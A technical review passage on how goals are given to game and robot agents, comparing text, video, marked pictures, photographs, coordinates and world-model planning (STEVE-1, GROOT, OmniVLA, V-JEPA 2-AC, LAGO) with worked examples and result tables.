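Visual goals caused mistakes of their own. When the goal clip showed someone punching a cow, STEVE-1 sometimes punched the nearest animal, which is useful only if there is no cow nearby. When a clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. Many of the clips that MineCLIP had found for the prior were like this, so the team replaced each one with a clip from eight frames later.

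### One goal after another

STEVE-1 almost never built a tower when its only goal was a clip of tower building. It starts without any blocks, and the clip doesn't show how to get them. When its goal for the first half of the episode was a clip of someone collecting dirt, and its goal for the second half was the tower clip, it built a tower in 50 per cent of trials. Its success rate at making wooden planks also rose from near zero to 70 per cent when a wood-collecting goal came first.

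In both cases, a person chose the steps and their order, and the switch came after a fixed time whether or not the agent had finished the first step. The results therefore show that STEVE-1 can carry out parts of a plan, but not that it can make one. After more training, it sometimes collected logs and built a small tower when given only the tower clip. Lifshitz and colleagues think this happened because the tower in the clip was made of logs, which incidentally showed the agent what material to collect.

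### Making the goal count for more

Even with a goal, the policy often did what VPT would have done anyway, such as running around and exploring. Robot models can ignore their instructions in a similar way. Lifshitz and colleagues countered this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. At each step the network scores the possible actions twice, once with the goal and once without it, and the agent uses

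scores = (1 + λ) f(o,z) − λ f(o)

where f(o,z) are the scores given the observations o and the goal z, f(o) are the scores without the goal, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. With λ = 0, this is the ordinary policy. To make f(o) available, the team hid the goal in 10 per cent of the training examples.

The scores are logits, which the network turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. In terms of probabilities, the formula becomes

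p_λ(a) ∝ p(a|o,z) × [p(a|o,z) / p(a|o)]^λ

so guidance favours the actions that the goal makes more likely, whatever their probability was to begin with.

In an invented example, the agent can either walk or dig, and the goal clip shows digging:

| | Score for walking | Score for digging | Probability of digging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the goal | 2 | 0 | 12% |
| With the goal, λ = 0 | 2 | 1 | 27% |
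| λ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| λ = 3 | 2 | 4 | 88% |
| λ = 6 | 2 | 7 | 99% |

The goal more than doubles the probability of digging, but without guidance the agent would still mostly walk. At λ = 3, the score for digging is 4 × 1 − 3 × 0 = 4 and the score for walking is 4 × 2 − 3 × 2 = 2, so the agent mostly digs. Breaking a block in Minecraft requires holding down the mouse button for many steps in a row, so an agent that keeps walking away will rarely break one.

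Compared with λ = 0, guidance raised the amount of dirt collected 7.5-fold, wood 15-fold and seeds 23-fold. Distance travelled rose only 1.7-fold, perhaps because the agent already tended to run around. Dirt and wood collection peaked with λ between about 5 and 7 and then declined. Strong guidance amplifies every difference between the two sets of scores, including some that are presumably errors.

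### The effect of wording

The amount of dirt STEVE-1 collected also depended heavily on how the user phrased the instruction:

| Instruction | Average dirt collected |
|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 |
| "get dirt" followed by "dig hole", "dig dirt", "gather a ton of dirt" and "collect dirt" | 26.7 |

To a person, the last two prompts mean nearly the same thing, apart from the hint about quantity. The longer one collected 2.9 times as much dirt, so ambiguity in the task does not explain why "get dirt" failed. The repeated phrases probably moved the embedding closer to the embeddings of clips of players digging. Some of the gap between text and visual goals may therefore come from the translation into z, and better phrasing or a better prior could close that part. Meanwhile, users have to find the right phrasing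 by trial and error, which makes typing an instruction less convenient.

### GROOT and longer video goals

A clip of 0.8 seconds shows little of how to do a task. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *GROOT* that goals based on outcomes lack this information, since a picture of a house doesn't show how to build it. Their agent, also called GROOT, takes a longer video of someone playing as its goal and accepts no text, so it needed no labels.

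During training, an encoder compresses a gameplay video into a set of vectors, and the policy uses them to reproduce the player's actions. If the vectors could carry every detail, the policy might learn to copy the video instead of pursuing its goal. A penalty discourages this by keeping the vectors close to what a second encoder predicts from only the earlier part of the video. LangLfP's latent plan works in much the same way. With the penalty, GROOT collected about twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood as without it.

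Experienced players compared videos of the agents on 30 tasks. GROOT scored 150 Elo points higher than the best version of STEVE-1, which corresponds to winning 70 per cent of comparisons. Its lead was large on building tasks, where the procedure matters, but STEVE-1 with visual goals did better at crafting.

Diamonds lie deep underground, so the team gave each agent a video of digging down and then one of mining horizontally. GROOT found diamonds in four of 25 runs and STEVE-1 in none. That difference is small, but GROOT also stayed at the right depth for a long time, while STEVE-1 soon descended to the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world. Cai and colleagues also found that GROOT was sensitive to the choice of video, much as STEVE-1 was to wording.

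### Marking the target in a picture

Text and video are both inconvenient for picking out one particular sheep. In *ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025), the user marks an object in an image from their own viewpoint and chooses an interaction, such as breaking or approaching. The mark is meant to avoid both the vagueness of describing position in words and the irrelevant detail in a goal image. On a benchmark where the agent must act on the right object in the right place, STEVE-1 and GROOT scored below 20 per cent on most tasks. ROCKET-2 matched or exceeded an earlier agent that had reached more than 80 per cent.

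In *Attacca*, Seo and Yoon (2026) set a harder test, in which the target starts out of view and any interaction with the wrong kind of object counts as failure. They further trained all the policies below on the same demonstrations.

| Policy | Goal | Mining | Hunting | Placing blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | Text | 0.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| STEVE-1 | Video clip | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| GROOT | Video | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
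| JARVIS-VLA | Text | 8.0% | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| ROCKET-2 | Marked picture | 23.5% | 18.5% | 22.5% |
| Attacca | Marked picture | 39.0% | 47.5% | 47.0% |

The policies differ in more than their goals, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the goal's form. JARVIS-VLA, a vision-language model trained further on Minecraft, did better with text than STEVE-1 did with either kind of goal. Attacca and ROCKET-2 received the same pictures, and the difference between them comes from training.

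ROCKET-2 learned from goal pictures taken from the same recording as the actions, as in hindsight relabelling, so it could succeed in training by moving until its view matched the picture. In two test scenarios, it succeeded 75 per cent of the time when the picture showed the target from close by, but only 24 per cent when the picture was taken from far away. In one run it walked up to a diamond, then backed off until its view resembled the goal picture. Attacca trained on pictures from other Minecraft worlds, where matching the view was impossible, and succeeded 89 per cent of the time with both kinds of picture.

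Seo and Yoon also gave the policies goals in sequence, with each task starting where the last one ended. The first goal in one sequence was to get an oak log, and STEVE-1 succeeded 58 per cent of the time with a clip and 16 per cent with text. It completed all three goals in at most 2 per cent of runs, compared with 54 per cent for Attacca. STEVE-1's tower task had been easier in this respect, because the agent already carried the dirt it needed for the second goal.

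### Text, images and sketches in one model

In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, the company's general AI model, on play from several games. The resulting agent, which has no separate prior, writes its mouse and keyboard actions as text and processes instructions and images in the same stream. Users can type a request in several languages or in emojis, supply a picture, or sketch on the current game screen. When a user drew a tree and asked the agent to find that kind of object and interact with it appropriately, it chopped one down. It also built a campfire from a diagram, with a larger Gemini model issuing the instructions.

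STEVE-1 learned from visual goals and needed a prior to accept text. SIMA 2 was trained on recorded play with written English instructions, and its ability to use pictures and other languages carried over from Gemini. But without training on play, two versions of Gemini succeeded at only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of tasks in the games used to train SIMA 2.

SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, in those games. SIMA 2 was not trained to play Minecraft, but it completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. The agent had 15 starting worlds for each task and could fail in many of them, so its success rate was not 52 per cent. These tests used only text instructions. The evidence that SIMA 2 can follow pictures and sketches consists of individual examples, which don't show how reliably it does so or whether pictures and sketches work better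 than words.

The newest game agents can play for much longer than the few minutes over which STEVE-1 was tested. Lumine 2 (Zou, 2026) finished the main story of the commercial game *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours, and also finished an expansion that was not in its training data. Its recurring failures now come mostly from problems with memory and with learning during play, and no longer from controlling the character.

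## Destinations given as photographs, words or coordinates: OmniVLA

Navigation is a useful test of goal specifications because different kinds can describe the same destination, and it is easy to measure how close the robot gets. For example, to send a wheeled robot to a recycling bin across a car park, a user can supply a photograph taken beside the bin, a position such as 40 metres ahead and 10 to the left, the words "the recycling bin", or a route such as "go past the bicycle racks and stop at the bin". Navigation also avoids gripping, which was one of the main things that went wrong in BC-Z.

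If someone moves the bin ten metres, the four goals no longer specify the same destination. The position now leads the robot to an empty patch of tarmac, although the words still direct it to the bin. The photograph shows the bin against its old background, so it is hard to predict which of the two the robot will head for.

In *OmniVLA*, Hirose, Glossop and colleagues (2025) trained one model to accept destinations given as photographs, positions or words, alone or in combination. Teams with some of the same members at the University of California, Berkeley, had earlier built several robots that steered only by photographs.

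### From one photograph to the next

One of these earlier systems was ViNT, the Visual Navigation Transformer. Shah, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) trained it on more than 100 hours of recordings from eight types of robot, using hindsight relabelling. The network receives the current camera picture, five earlier ones and a picture from later in the same recording. It predicts the next five points on the robot's path and the number of time steps to the later picture. Training requires only video and actions, so almost any mobile robot can supply the recordings.

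An early version encoded the goal picture by itself and often ignored it. The team then stacked the current and goal pictures and encoded them together, because the policy mainly needs the difference between the two. GRIF encodes a start image with its goal image for much the same reason.

A photograph taken around three corners shows nothing that the robot can see now, so the policy can only reach places nearby. For longer journeys, ViNT stores a graph of photographs. An edge joins two photographs if the robot has driven between the places they show or the network predicts that it could. A planner picks a path through the graph, and the robot drives to each photographed place in turn.

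OmniVLA does the same with photographs, and it can reach the place where one was taken from up to 3 metres away. Someone first steers the robot along the route while it saves one picture a second. The robot then repeatedly finds the stored picture that best matches its current view and takes the next one as its goal. At half a metre per second, a 200-metre route would need 400 pictures.

Such a graph covers only places the robot has visited. To search new places, ViNT used a second network to generate pictures of where the robot might go next. *NoMaD* (Sridhar, Shah and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for the second network by hiding the goal image in half of the training examples, so that the policy also learned to drive without a goal.

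Without a goal, a robot at a junction could sensibly turn left or right, but the average of the two paths may lead into a wall. NoMaD therefore generates its path by diffusion, starting from random numbers and removing noise in ten steps, so the robot may turn left on one attempt and right on the next. The table compares NoMaD with ViNT on real robots.

| Policy | Success searching new places | Collisions per search | Success reaching photographs in visited places |
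|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT with generated pictures | 77% | 1.7 | 90% |
| ViNT with hidden goals | 50% | 1.0 | 30% |
| NoMaD | 98% | 0.2 | 90% |

Hiding goals seems to have made ViNT much worse at reaching places shown in photographs, probably because ViNT outputs a single path. Hiding them just as often did not make NoMaD any worse at this. How well one policy can handle several kinds of goal may therefore depend on how it represents its actions.

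### When the photograph no longer matches

A stored photograph shows how a place looked at one moment. By evening the shadows have moved and the windows are lit, and a parked van may cover the doorway that identified the spot. The policy has to learn to distinguish such changes from signs that it is in the wrong place. Ordinary hindsight relabelling gives it little practice at this, because the goal image comes from the same drive, usually seconds later, in the same light.

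Places that look alike cause a different problem. In an office with identical corridors on two floors, the network may estimate that a photograph from the second floor is a few steps from one taken on the first. The graph then contains a shortcut that doesn't exist in the building, and the planner will use it because it is short. A robot that looks for the stored picture most similar to its view can also mistake which part of the route it is on.

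In *GemNav*, Böhm, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured how well photographs and positions work as goals in unfamiliar surroundings. They used 8.7 hours of recordings to adapt a general AI model to accept a photograph, a position or both. They then compared the paths it predicted with the paths that robots had driven. The table gives the average distance between the two, in metres.

| Recordings | Photograph | Position | Both |
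|---|---|---|---|
| From the training dataset, but held out | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| New roads and an industrial yard, new camera | 2.09 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Forest | 1.81 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Errors grew more with photographs than with positions, both in metres and in proportion. Positions did better partly because the last point of the predicted path is the goal itself, so the policy only has to repeat its input for that point. Each photograph also came from the same drive as the path, so the test didn't cover photographs that are, say, a month old.

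*VLingNav* (2026) tested a robot with changes in camera, viewpoint and lighting. It reports a much higher success rate than an earlier system, UniGoal, at finding places from photographs in a home, an office and outdoors, with 20 trials in each setting. The paper credits training on several navigation tasks, step-by-step reasoning and a memory kept in words. The experiment compared two complete systems, so it can't show how much each of these contributed.

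### Turning a spoken route into photographs

Few people have a photograph of where they want a robot to go. Shah, Osiński and colleagues (2022), in *LM-Nav*, built a system that accepts a written route but still drives by photographs. It combines three existing models without further training:

1. Someone drives the robot around the area. ViNG, an image-goal policy older than ViNT, links the recorded photographs into a graph.
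2. The language model GPT-3 reduces the instruction to an ordered list of landmarks, such as a stop sign and then a blue building.
3. CLIP, the picture-and-caption model that GRIF also used, estimates how well each stored photograph matches each landmark.
4. A search picks a route through the graph that passes good matches in the right order without being too long.
5. ViNG drives from photograph to photograph.

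For landmarks ℓ_1 to ℓ_n, the search looks for the route that maximises

γ^D × Π_i P(v_i | ℓ_i)

where D is the predicted number of steps along the whole route, v_i is the photograph chosen for landmark ℓ_i, and P is CLIP's estimate of the match. The factor γ is slightly less than 1 and penalises long routes.

A few extra words can settle which of two similar objects the user means. In an invented example, a road has one stop sign 40 steps away and another 100 steps away. CLIP gives their photographs probabilities of 0.30 and 0.35, and γ is 0.99. The nearer sign scores 0.30 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.20 and the farther one 0.35 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so the robot goes to the nearer one. If the instruction first mentions a blue building 95 steps along the road, going there and then back to the nearer sign takes 150 steps, and that sign's score falls to about 0.07. The farther sign still scores 0.13, so the robot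 picks that one. Both scores should also include CLIP's match for the building, but it is the same for each.

The team tested LM-Nav outdoors on 20 instructions, covering more than 6 kilometres in total, with destinations up to 800 metres away. LM-Nav also used GPS when it built the graph, which should help prevent false shortcuts between places that look alike. But it still needed the earlier drive, and complicated instructions worked only if the examples in GPT-3's prompt were well chosen.

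*Mobility VLA* (Xu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a video tour recorded on an earlier visit. Its system accepts requests that combine words with a picture.

### Positions as goals

A position is the most compact of these goals, with just two numbers: metres ahead of the robot and metres to its left. The numbers change as the robot moves. If p_g is the destination on a fixed map, p_t the robot's position and ψ_t its heading, then the policy receives

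g_t = R(−ψ_t)(p_g − p_t)

where R(−ψ_t) rotates the map to match the direction the robot is facing. A destination 20 metres straight ahead starts as (20, 0). If the robot drives 5 metres forward and turns left by 90 degrees, the destination is 15 metres to its right, or (0, −15).

A destination's coordinates stay the same when the light changes or a van parks there, and they distinguish two corridors that look identical. If a robot recorded its own movements, the recordings also provide training labels without manual annotation. But the robot needs to know where it is. If it tracks its movement by its wheels and its initial heading is wrong by 5 degrees, it will end up almost 9 metres from a destination 100 metres away. The user also has to know the coordinates, which don't show whether a fence is in the way.

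ViNT could already be adapted to accept positions or turn-by-turn directions by replacing its goal-image encoder with a small new network and training further. Each kind of goal needed its own adaptation, whereas OmniVLA accepts all of them with the same weights.

### One model for all three

OmniVLA starts from OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model. Image encoders process the current view and the goal photograph, and a language model with about 7 billion parameters combines the results with the goal's coordinates and the written instruction. OmniVLA outputs a path of eight points.

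Most recordings lack at least one of the three kinds of goal, and users rarely supply all three. In training, OmniVLA therefore receives a random selection of the goals available for each recording, and a mask stops the network from using the inputs for the others. The same mask blocks the inputs for any goal the user leaves out. Random selection also helps when a recording has all three kinds, because a position nearly determines where to drive, and a network that always received one could learn to ignore the accompanying sentence.

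According to the project page for *OmniVLA*, the training data cover 9,500 hours and ten types of robot or other platform. Much of the data needed new actions. Some of the footage came from cars, which move very differently from small robots, so the team trained another model to generate suitable actions for it. For the language data, a vision-language model wrote sentences such as "move toward X", and another program generated movements towards the object. This let the team use YouTube videos, which contain no robot actions.

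Hirose and colleagues' code draws four examples from the language data for every one from each of the other three collections, so the language data makes up 57 per cent of each batch. In Octo, by contrast, goal images were more common than instructions.

### "Keep to the grass"

Suppose a robot stands at the edge of a park, with a gate 40 metres straight ahead. A paved path leads to the gate, and a lawn runs beside the path. The path is full of children, so the user asks the robot to keep to the grass.

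A photograph taken at the gate is the same whichever way the robot came, and so are the coordinates (40, 0). No single image can express "keep to the grass", just as none can express "close the drawer slowly". The user could supply a series of photographs taken across the lawn, but someone would have to drive over the lawn first, and the series would tie the robot to one path when any path across the grass would do.

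LM-Nav has no good way to handle this instruction either. If GPT-3 listed "grass" as a landmark, the robot could satisfy that landmark by passing one place where a photograph showed grass, and then return to the path.

With OmniVLA, the user can give the position and the sentence together. Halfway across, the position has become about (20, 0), and the sentence is unchanged. At each step the policy can use the position to find the direction of the gate and the camera picture to find the grass. If the lawn ends 5 metres before the gate, the robot still has to work out that it may cross the paving there, because the sentence doesn't cover that case.

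In ten environments, the team tested goals that combined a position with an instruction about how to move. They also showed the robot following such instructions without a position. These instructions tested generalisation, since the original training sentences mostly named an object to approach. The published videos are only examples, so they don't show how often the robot fails to follow the instructions.

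### Did training on several kinds of goal help?

Hirose and colleagues report that OmniVLA outperformed specialised policies with every kind of goal. They argue that learning several kinds together makes more data usable and gives the network a better understanding of places. But OmniVLA is far larger than the older image-goal policies, with about 8.3 billion parameters to ViNT's 31 million, and it started from a pretrained model. Isolating the effect of mixing goals would require training the same network on each kind separately.

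Later tests by other teams were less favourable. Böhm and colleagues ran OmniVLA on a four-legged robot and measured how close it came to the destination, averaged over five attempts. The clear route was 10 to 12 metres long, and the robot started facing one of two directions.

| Goal given to OmniVLA | Clear route, first direction | Clear route, second direction | Detour around obstacles | Chemical yard |
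|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1.77 | 1.13 | – | – |
| Position | 0.32 | 0.48 | 3.23 | 15.89 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.91 | 5.13 | 16.54 |

GemNav stopped within half a metre of the goal on average in each of these tests that it ran. When the goal was a photograph, OmniVLA did better than the specialists. ViNT and NoMaD reliably approached the goal from only one of the two starting directions. But the route was at least 9 metres long, whereas OmniVLA's photographs are meant for 3 metres, and none of these policies had intermediate photographs to follow.

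On recorded drives, OmniVLA's predictions from photographs had about the same average error as NoMaD's on the familiar dataset (2.55 metres against 2.58) and a larger one in the forest (2.95 metres against 2.41). These results don't clearly show that learning from words and positions improved OmniVLA's use of photographs.

Adding a photograph to a position didn't reliably help OmniVLA either, and three of the four averages got worse. The two goals may have conflicted, but with five attempts each, the smaller differences may mean little.

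When given positions as goals, OmniVLA struggled mainly with obstacles. It came within half a metre of the goal on the clear route but got only about halfway through the yard, where no direct route existed. The cause is probably its output more than its mixture of goals, because it learned to output a single path by minimising squared distance. The standard version of GemNav, which assigns probabilities to many possible positions, got around the obstacles every time. A version that output a single path but was otherwise identical drove into them in all ten attempts. NoMaD had already solved the same problem at junctions by using diffusion.

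A policy trained only for positions also has an advantage when it is built for one robot. *Less Is More* (2026) compares such a policy with OmniVLA on a legged robot and concludes that large, mixed datasets don't necessarily produce accurate navigation. One cause it identifies is that OmniVLA always learned to predict eight more points, even when the destination was fewer than eight points away, so it tends to plan past its goal. Another is that much of OmniVLA's data came from robots that steer like cars, while a legged robot can move in other ways.

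The case for mixing is probably strongest for goals given in words, because language data are the scarcest and the other recordings can still teach the robot to drive. GemNav doesn't accept instructions, so its results aren't evidence for or against this.

OmniVLA's size also causes delays. It usually runs on a separate workstation, and a pedestrian may step in front of the robot before the model's output arrives. In *AsyncVLA*, Hirose, Glossop and colleagues (2026) added a network about a hundredth of the size that runs on the robot and corrects the path using the latest picture. They tested it with goals given as positions and instructions, under delays of up to 6 seconds, and report a success rate 40 per cent higher than the best earlier methods.

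A navigation system can also accept several kinds of goal without training its driving model on any of them. *An Efficient and Multi-Modal Navigation System with One-Step World Model* (2026) uses a model that predicts what the camera would see after each of several possible movements. A separate rule then scores the predicted pictures by their similarity to the photograph for an image goal, by how well they match the text for an instruction, or by estimated depth for a position. In 150 trials across five scenes, this system did better than the policies it was compared with, including OmniVLA.

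## Planning towards a goal image: V-JEPA 2-AC

A goal image is the same kind of data as the pictures from a robot's camera, so one encoder can turn both into vectors. The distance between the vectors then measures progress without any labels. With an instruction, another model, such as the classifier of Nair and colleagues, has to judge how far a scene fulfils the sentence. That model has to be trained on scenes with descriptions.

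A robot can even measure progress before it moves if it has a world model, a learned model that predicts future observations or their encodings. It can then compare the predicted result of each possible movement with the goal. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta presented in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), controls a robot arm in this way. The whole system still chooses an action from an observation and a goal, but no network learns to output that action. The system searches for it instead. (Other robots use a world model to draw a subgoal image and leave the movements to a separate policy.)

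### Training the world model

Training has two stages. The first produces the encoder, V-JEPA 2, from more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. The training program hides patches of a video, and the network learns to predict the encodings of the hidden patches from the visible ones. Because it doesn't have to predict pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

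For the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a network of about 300 million parameters to predict how an arm's movements change the encoding. They used just under 62 hours of Droid, a public collection of recordings of people operating Franka robot arms. Each action consists of seven numbers. Three give the change in the hand's position, three give the change in its orientation and one gives the change in the gripper.

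The team ignored Droid's information about which task each person was doing and whether the attempt succeeded. A policy trained by behavioural cloning would learn to repeat a failed grasp, but a world model can learn from failed grasps as well as successful ones, because both show what happens when the gripper closes in a particular place.

### Searching for the next movement

To choose a movement, V-JEPA 2-AC goes through these steps:

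1. Encode the current camera picture as z_k and the goal image as z_g.
2. Draw many random sequences of T actions.
3. Predict the encoding that each sequence would lead to.
4. Score each sequence by the distance between its predicted encoding and z_g.
5. Draw new sequences close to the best ones, and repeat steps 3 to 5 several times.
6. Execute the first action of the resulting sequence, take a new picture and start again.

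The search minimises

E(a_1:T) = ‖P(a_1:T; s_k, z_k) − z_g‖₁

where s_k is the current state of the hand and gripper, and P is the predicted encoding after the actions a_1 to a_T. The bars with the subscript 1 mean that the absolute differences between the two encodings are added up, number by number.

A real encoding has about 360,000 numbers, but an invented one with three is enough to show the procedure. Suppose the current picture is encoded as (1, 1, 0) and the goal image as (4, 1, 3), so the distance is 3 + 0 + 3 = 6. The planner considers three single movements:

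| Movement | Predicted encoding | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm left | (3, 1, 0) | 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 |
| 4 cm right | (0, 1, 0) | 4 + 0 + 3 = 7 |
| 6 cm left and 2 cm down | (3, 2, 2) | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

The third movement is the best so far. If the planner keeps the best two, it averages them to get 5 cm left and 1 cm down, then draws the next candidates around that point. This kind of search is called the cross-entropy method.

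Suppose the search ends there and the robot makes the average movement. If the new picture is encoded as (2, 1, 0), the distance is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, which is less progress than the model predicted for either of the two movements. The planner continues from the new picture. The real model made a similar error in one test, where the hand had to move 10 cm but the best-scoring movement was about 5 cm. After such an error the hand needs extra steps, but it can still reach the goal.

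In the robot tests, the planner looked one action ahead and scored 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action on one graphics processor. The team tried the same search with Cosmos, a model that generates video, after training it further on Droid. Cosmos took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, so each prediction took about 150 times as long.

### Results on two robots

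Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid, without collecting any data there. Their main baseline was Octo, the policy that accepts both instructions and goal images. They trained it further on all of Droid with relabelled goal images. The table averages results from the two laboratories, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

| Task | Goal images supplied | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
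|---|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 1 | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the hand | 1 | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the hand | 1 | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 3 | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 3 | 65% | 10% |

In the second laboratory, Cosmos moved the hand to the right position 80 per cent of the time but never completed a pick-and-place task.

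Octo learned from far more robot recordings than V-JEPA 2-AC, which used about 23,000. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because V-JEPA 2-AC also had an encoder trained on far more video. Camera placement mattered too, because the model has to infer from the picture which way "left" is for the robot, often without seeing the robot's base. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

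For pick-and-place, a person supplied a final goal image and two subgoal images, the first showing the object in the gripper and the second showing it near its destination. The planner planned towards the first subgoal for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four. As with STEVE-1's tower, a person divided the task into stages and decided in advance when to switch between them.

These images probably made the task easier in ways that the table doesn't show. Picking up and placing the box succeeded 65 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for grasping it alone. Since picking up the box includes grasping it, the separate grasping test must have been harder in some respect.

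### When getting closer is the wrong move

Suppose a cup is on the left of a table, the robot's hand is in the middle, and the goal image shows both on the right. To fetch the cup, the hand must first move left, away from its position in the goal image. A planner that looks only one action ahead will probably move the hand right without the cup, because that brings the hand closer to its goal position.

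Looking further ahead would help in principle, but errors accumulate as the model makes predictions from its own predictions. The search also grows exponentially with the number of steps. If there were ten possible actions at each step, there would be ten billion possible ten-step sequences.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2-AC on pick-and-place with only the final image as the goal, and it failed every time. The paper adds a second world model that predicts in larger jumps. A planner first searches for a sequence of jumps that leads to the goal, and the predicted encoding after the first jump becomes the subgoal for the ordinary planner. This raised success to 70 per cent with a cup and 60 per cent with a box, over 50 attempts each. The vision-language-action model π0.5, given text commands, scored 68 and 36 per cent.

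A larger model can also do some of these tasks without a second level. For *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 types of robot. In one simulated test, an appliance blocked the direct route to the goal, and planners with small models stayed stuck behind it. Planners with larger models got around it, but only after the team trained the models to predict ten steps, rather than two, from their own predictions.

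On a real arm, the largest model received one goal image for each task. The team also tested two policies that take text:

| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Goal image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Instruction | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Instruction | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The text policies did best on the hardest task. π0.5 picked up objects and placed them elsewhere in about half of its attempts, so it must be able to lift them. Zholus and colleagues suggest that it failed the lifting task because verbs such as "lift" are rare in Droid. A goal image of the raised object doesn't depend on the verbs in the training data. The models also differ in their training, so we can't tell from the table which kind of goal is better. To make each goal image, the team had to run the robot through a preset movement and place the object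 in its grip by hand.

### Walls and long distances

Distance between encodings can also be misleading when nothing has to be picked up. In TwoRoom, a simple simulation of two rooms joined by a door, a point just across the wall from the goal may look close to it even though the route through the door is long.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a small world model in this simulation. The planner succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts when the goal was 25 steps away, but in only 26 per cent when it was 100 steps away. The model's predictions remained accurate for at least 75 steps, and the problem was the score, which measured the distance between encodings. That distance rose with real distance at first, then levelled off and finally fell slightly, so moving away from a remote goal could improve the score. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent ended up further from the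 goal than it had started.

Singh then changed only the score and left the world model alone:

| Score | Extra cost of a goal across the wall | Goals reached at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between encodings | −4% | 26% |
| Distance between positions estimated from the encodings | 0% | 88% |
| Predicted number of steps | +24% | 98% |

The middle column compares goals at the same straight-line distance. Estimated positions measure that distance more accurately than the predicted number of steps does, but they don't account for the wall. The number of steps also needs no human labels, because the program can count the frames between two moments in a recording. ViNT learned to predict the same quantity for navigation.

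The learned score is less reliable when the world model is poor. With another set of weights, whose predictions were less accurate, planning with the learned score reached only 34 per cent of the goals, while planning with the estimated positions reached 70 per cent. These results all come from one toy environment, although *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) also found there that a learned estimate of the remaining cost captured the detour through the door. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) learns its score from the order of frames instead of their exact separation. For any starting frame, training makes the distance to a nearby later frame smaller than the distance to one further ahead.

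### Starting from words: LAGO

Assran and colleagues acknowledge that users may find it more natural to state goals in language. Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, built LAGO to let users do so without generating an image of the goal. LAGO's network predicts the next encoding from the current encoding and an action. The same network can also take the current encoding, an instruction and a number ρ between 0 and 1, and predict what the encoding should be once the agent has done that fraction of the task.

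The two uses rely on different training data. Predicting the effects of actions requires recorded actions but no instructions, and the team used 50,000 steps of mostly random movement. For the subgoals, they used 10,000 expert demonstrations with instructions but no actions. For ρ = 0.25, the correct subgoal is the frame a quarter of the way from the starting frame to the end of the demonstration.

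To follow an instruction, LAGO predicts five subgoals, at ρ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It then searches for actions with the cross-entropy method, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, but minimises

J = Σ_k λ^k × ( −τ log Σ_h exp(−d(ẑ_h, z_k)/τ) )

where z_k is the k-th subgoal, ẑ_h is the predicted encoding after h actions, and d is the average squared difference between them. When τ is small, the part in brackets is close to the shortest distance between the predicted route and that subgoal. The agent therefore only has to pass near each subgoal at some point. The factor λ, which is at most 1, can give later subgoals less weight. LAGO predicts all five again after each move.

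Barbeau and colleagues tested LAGO only in simulation. Their hardest navigation test, Kingdom, is a grid of obstacles and water, and stepping into the water ends the attempt. Instructions include "reach the left of the dragon". The table compares LAGO with a policy trained to imitate the same demonstrations and with DINO-WM, a planner that uses one goal image and the same frozen image encoder as LAGO.

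| Steps to the goal | LAGO, instruction | Cloned policy, instruction | DINO-WM, goal image | LAGO, perfect subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| 6 | 97% | 56% | 29% | 100% |
| 10 | 84% | 30% | 10% | 98% |
| 14 | 39% | 10% | 0% | 76% |
| 18 | 8% | 1% | 0% | 39% |

In the last column, points along the true shortest path replace the predicted subgoals. The gap between this column and the first shows how much LAGO loses through errors in its subgoals, and it is large on the longest routes.

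LAGO outperforms DINO-WM because of its subgoals, not because it uses words. When LAGO predicted only the final state from the instruction, it failed completely in Kingdom and TwoRoom. With five subgoals, it succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts at ten-step Kingdom goals and in all attempts in TwoRoom. An encoded goal offers little guidance when the agent is far from it, whether the goal comes from a photograph or a sentence.

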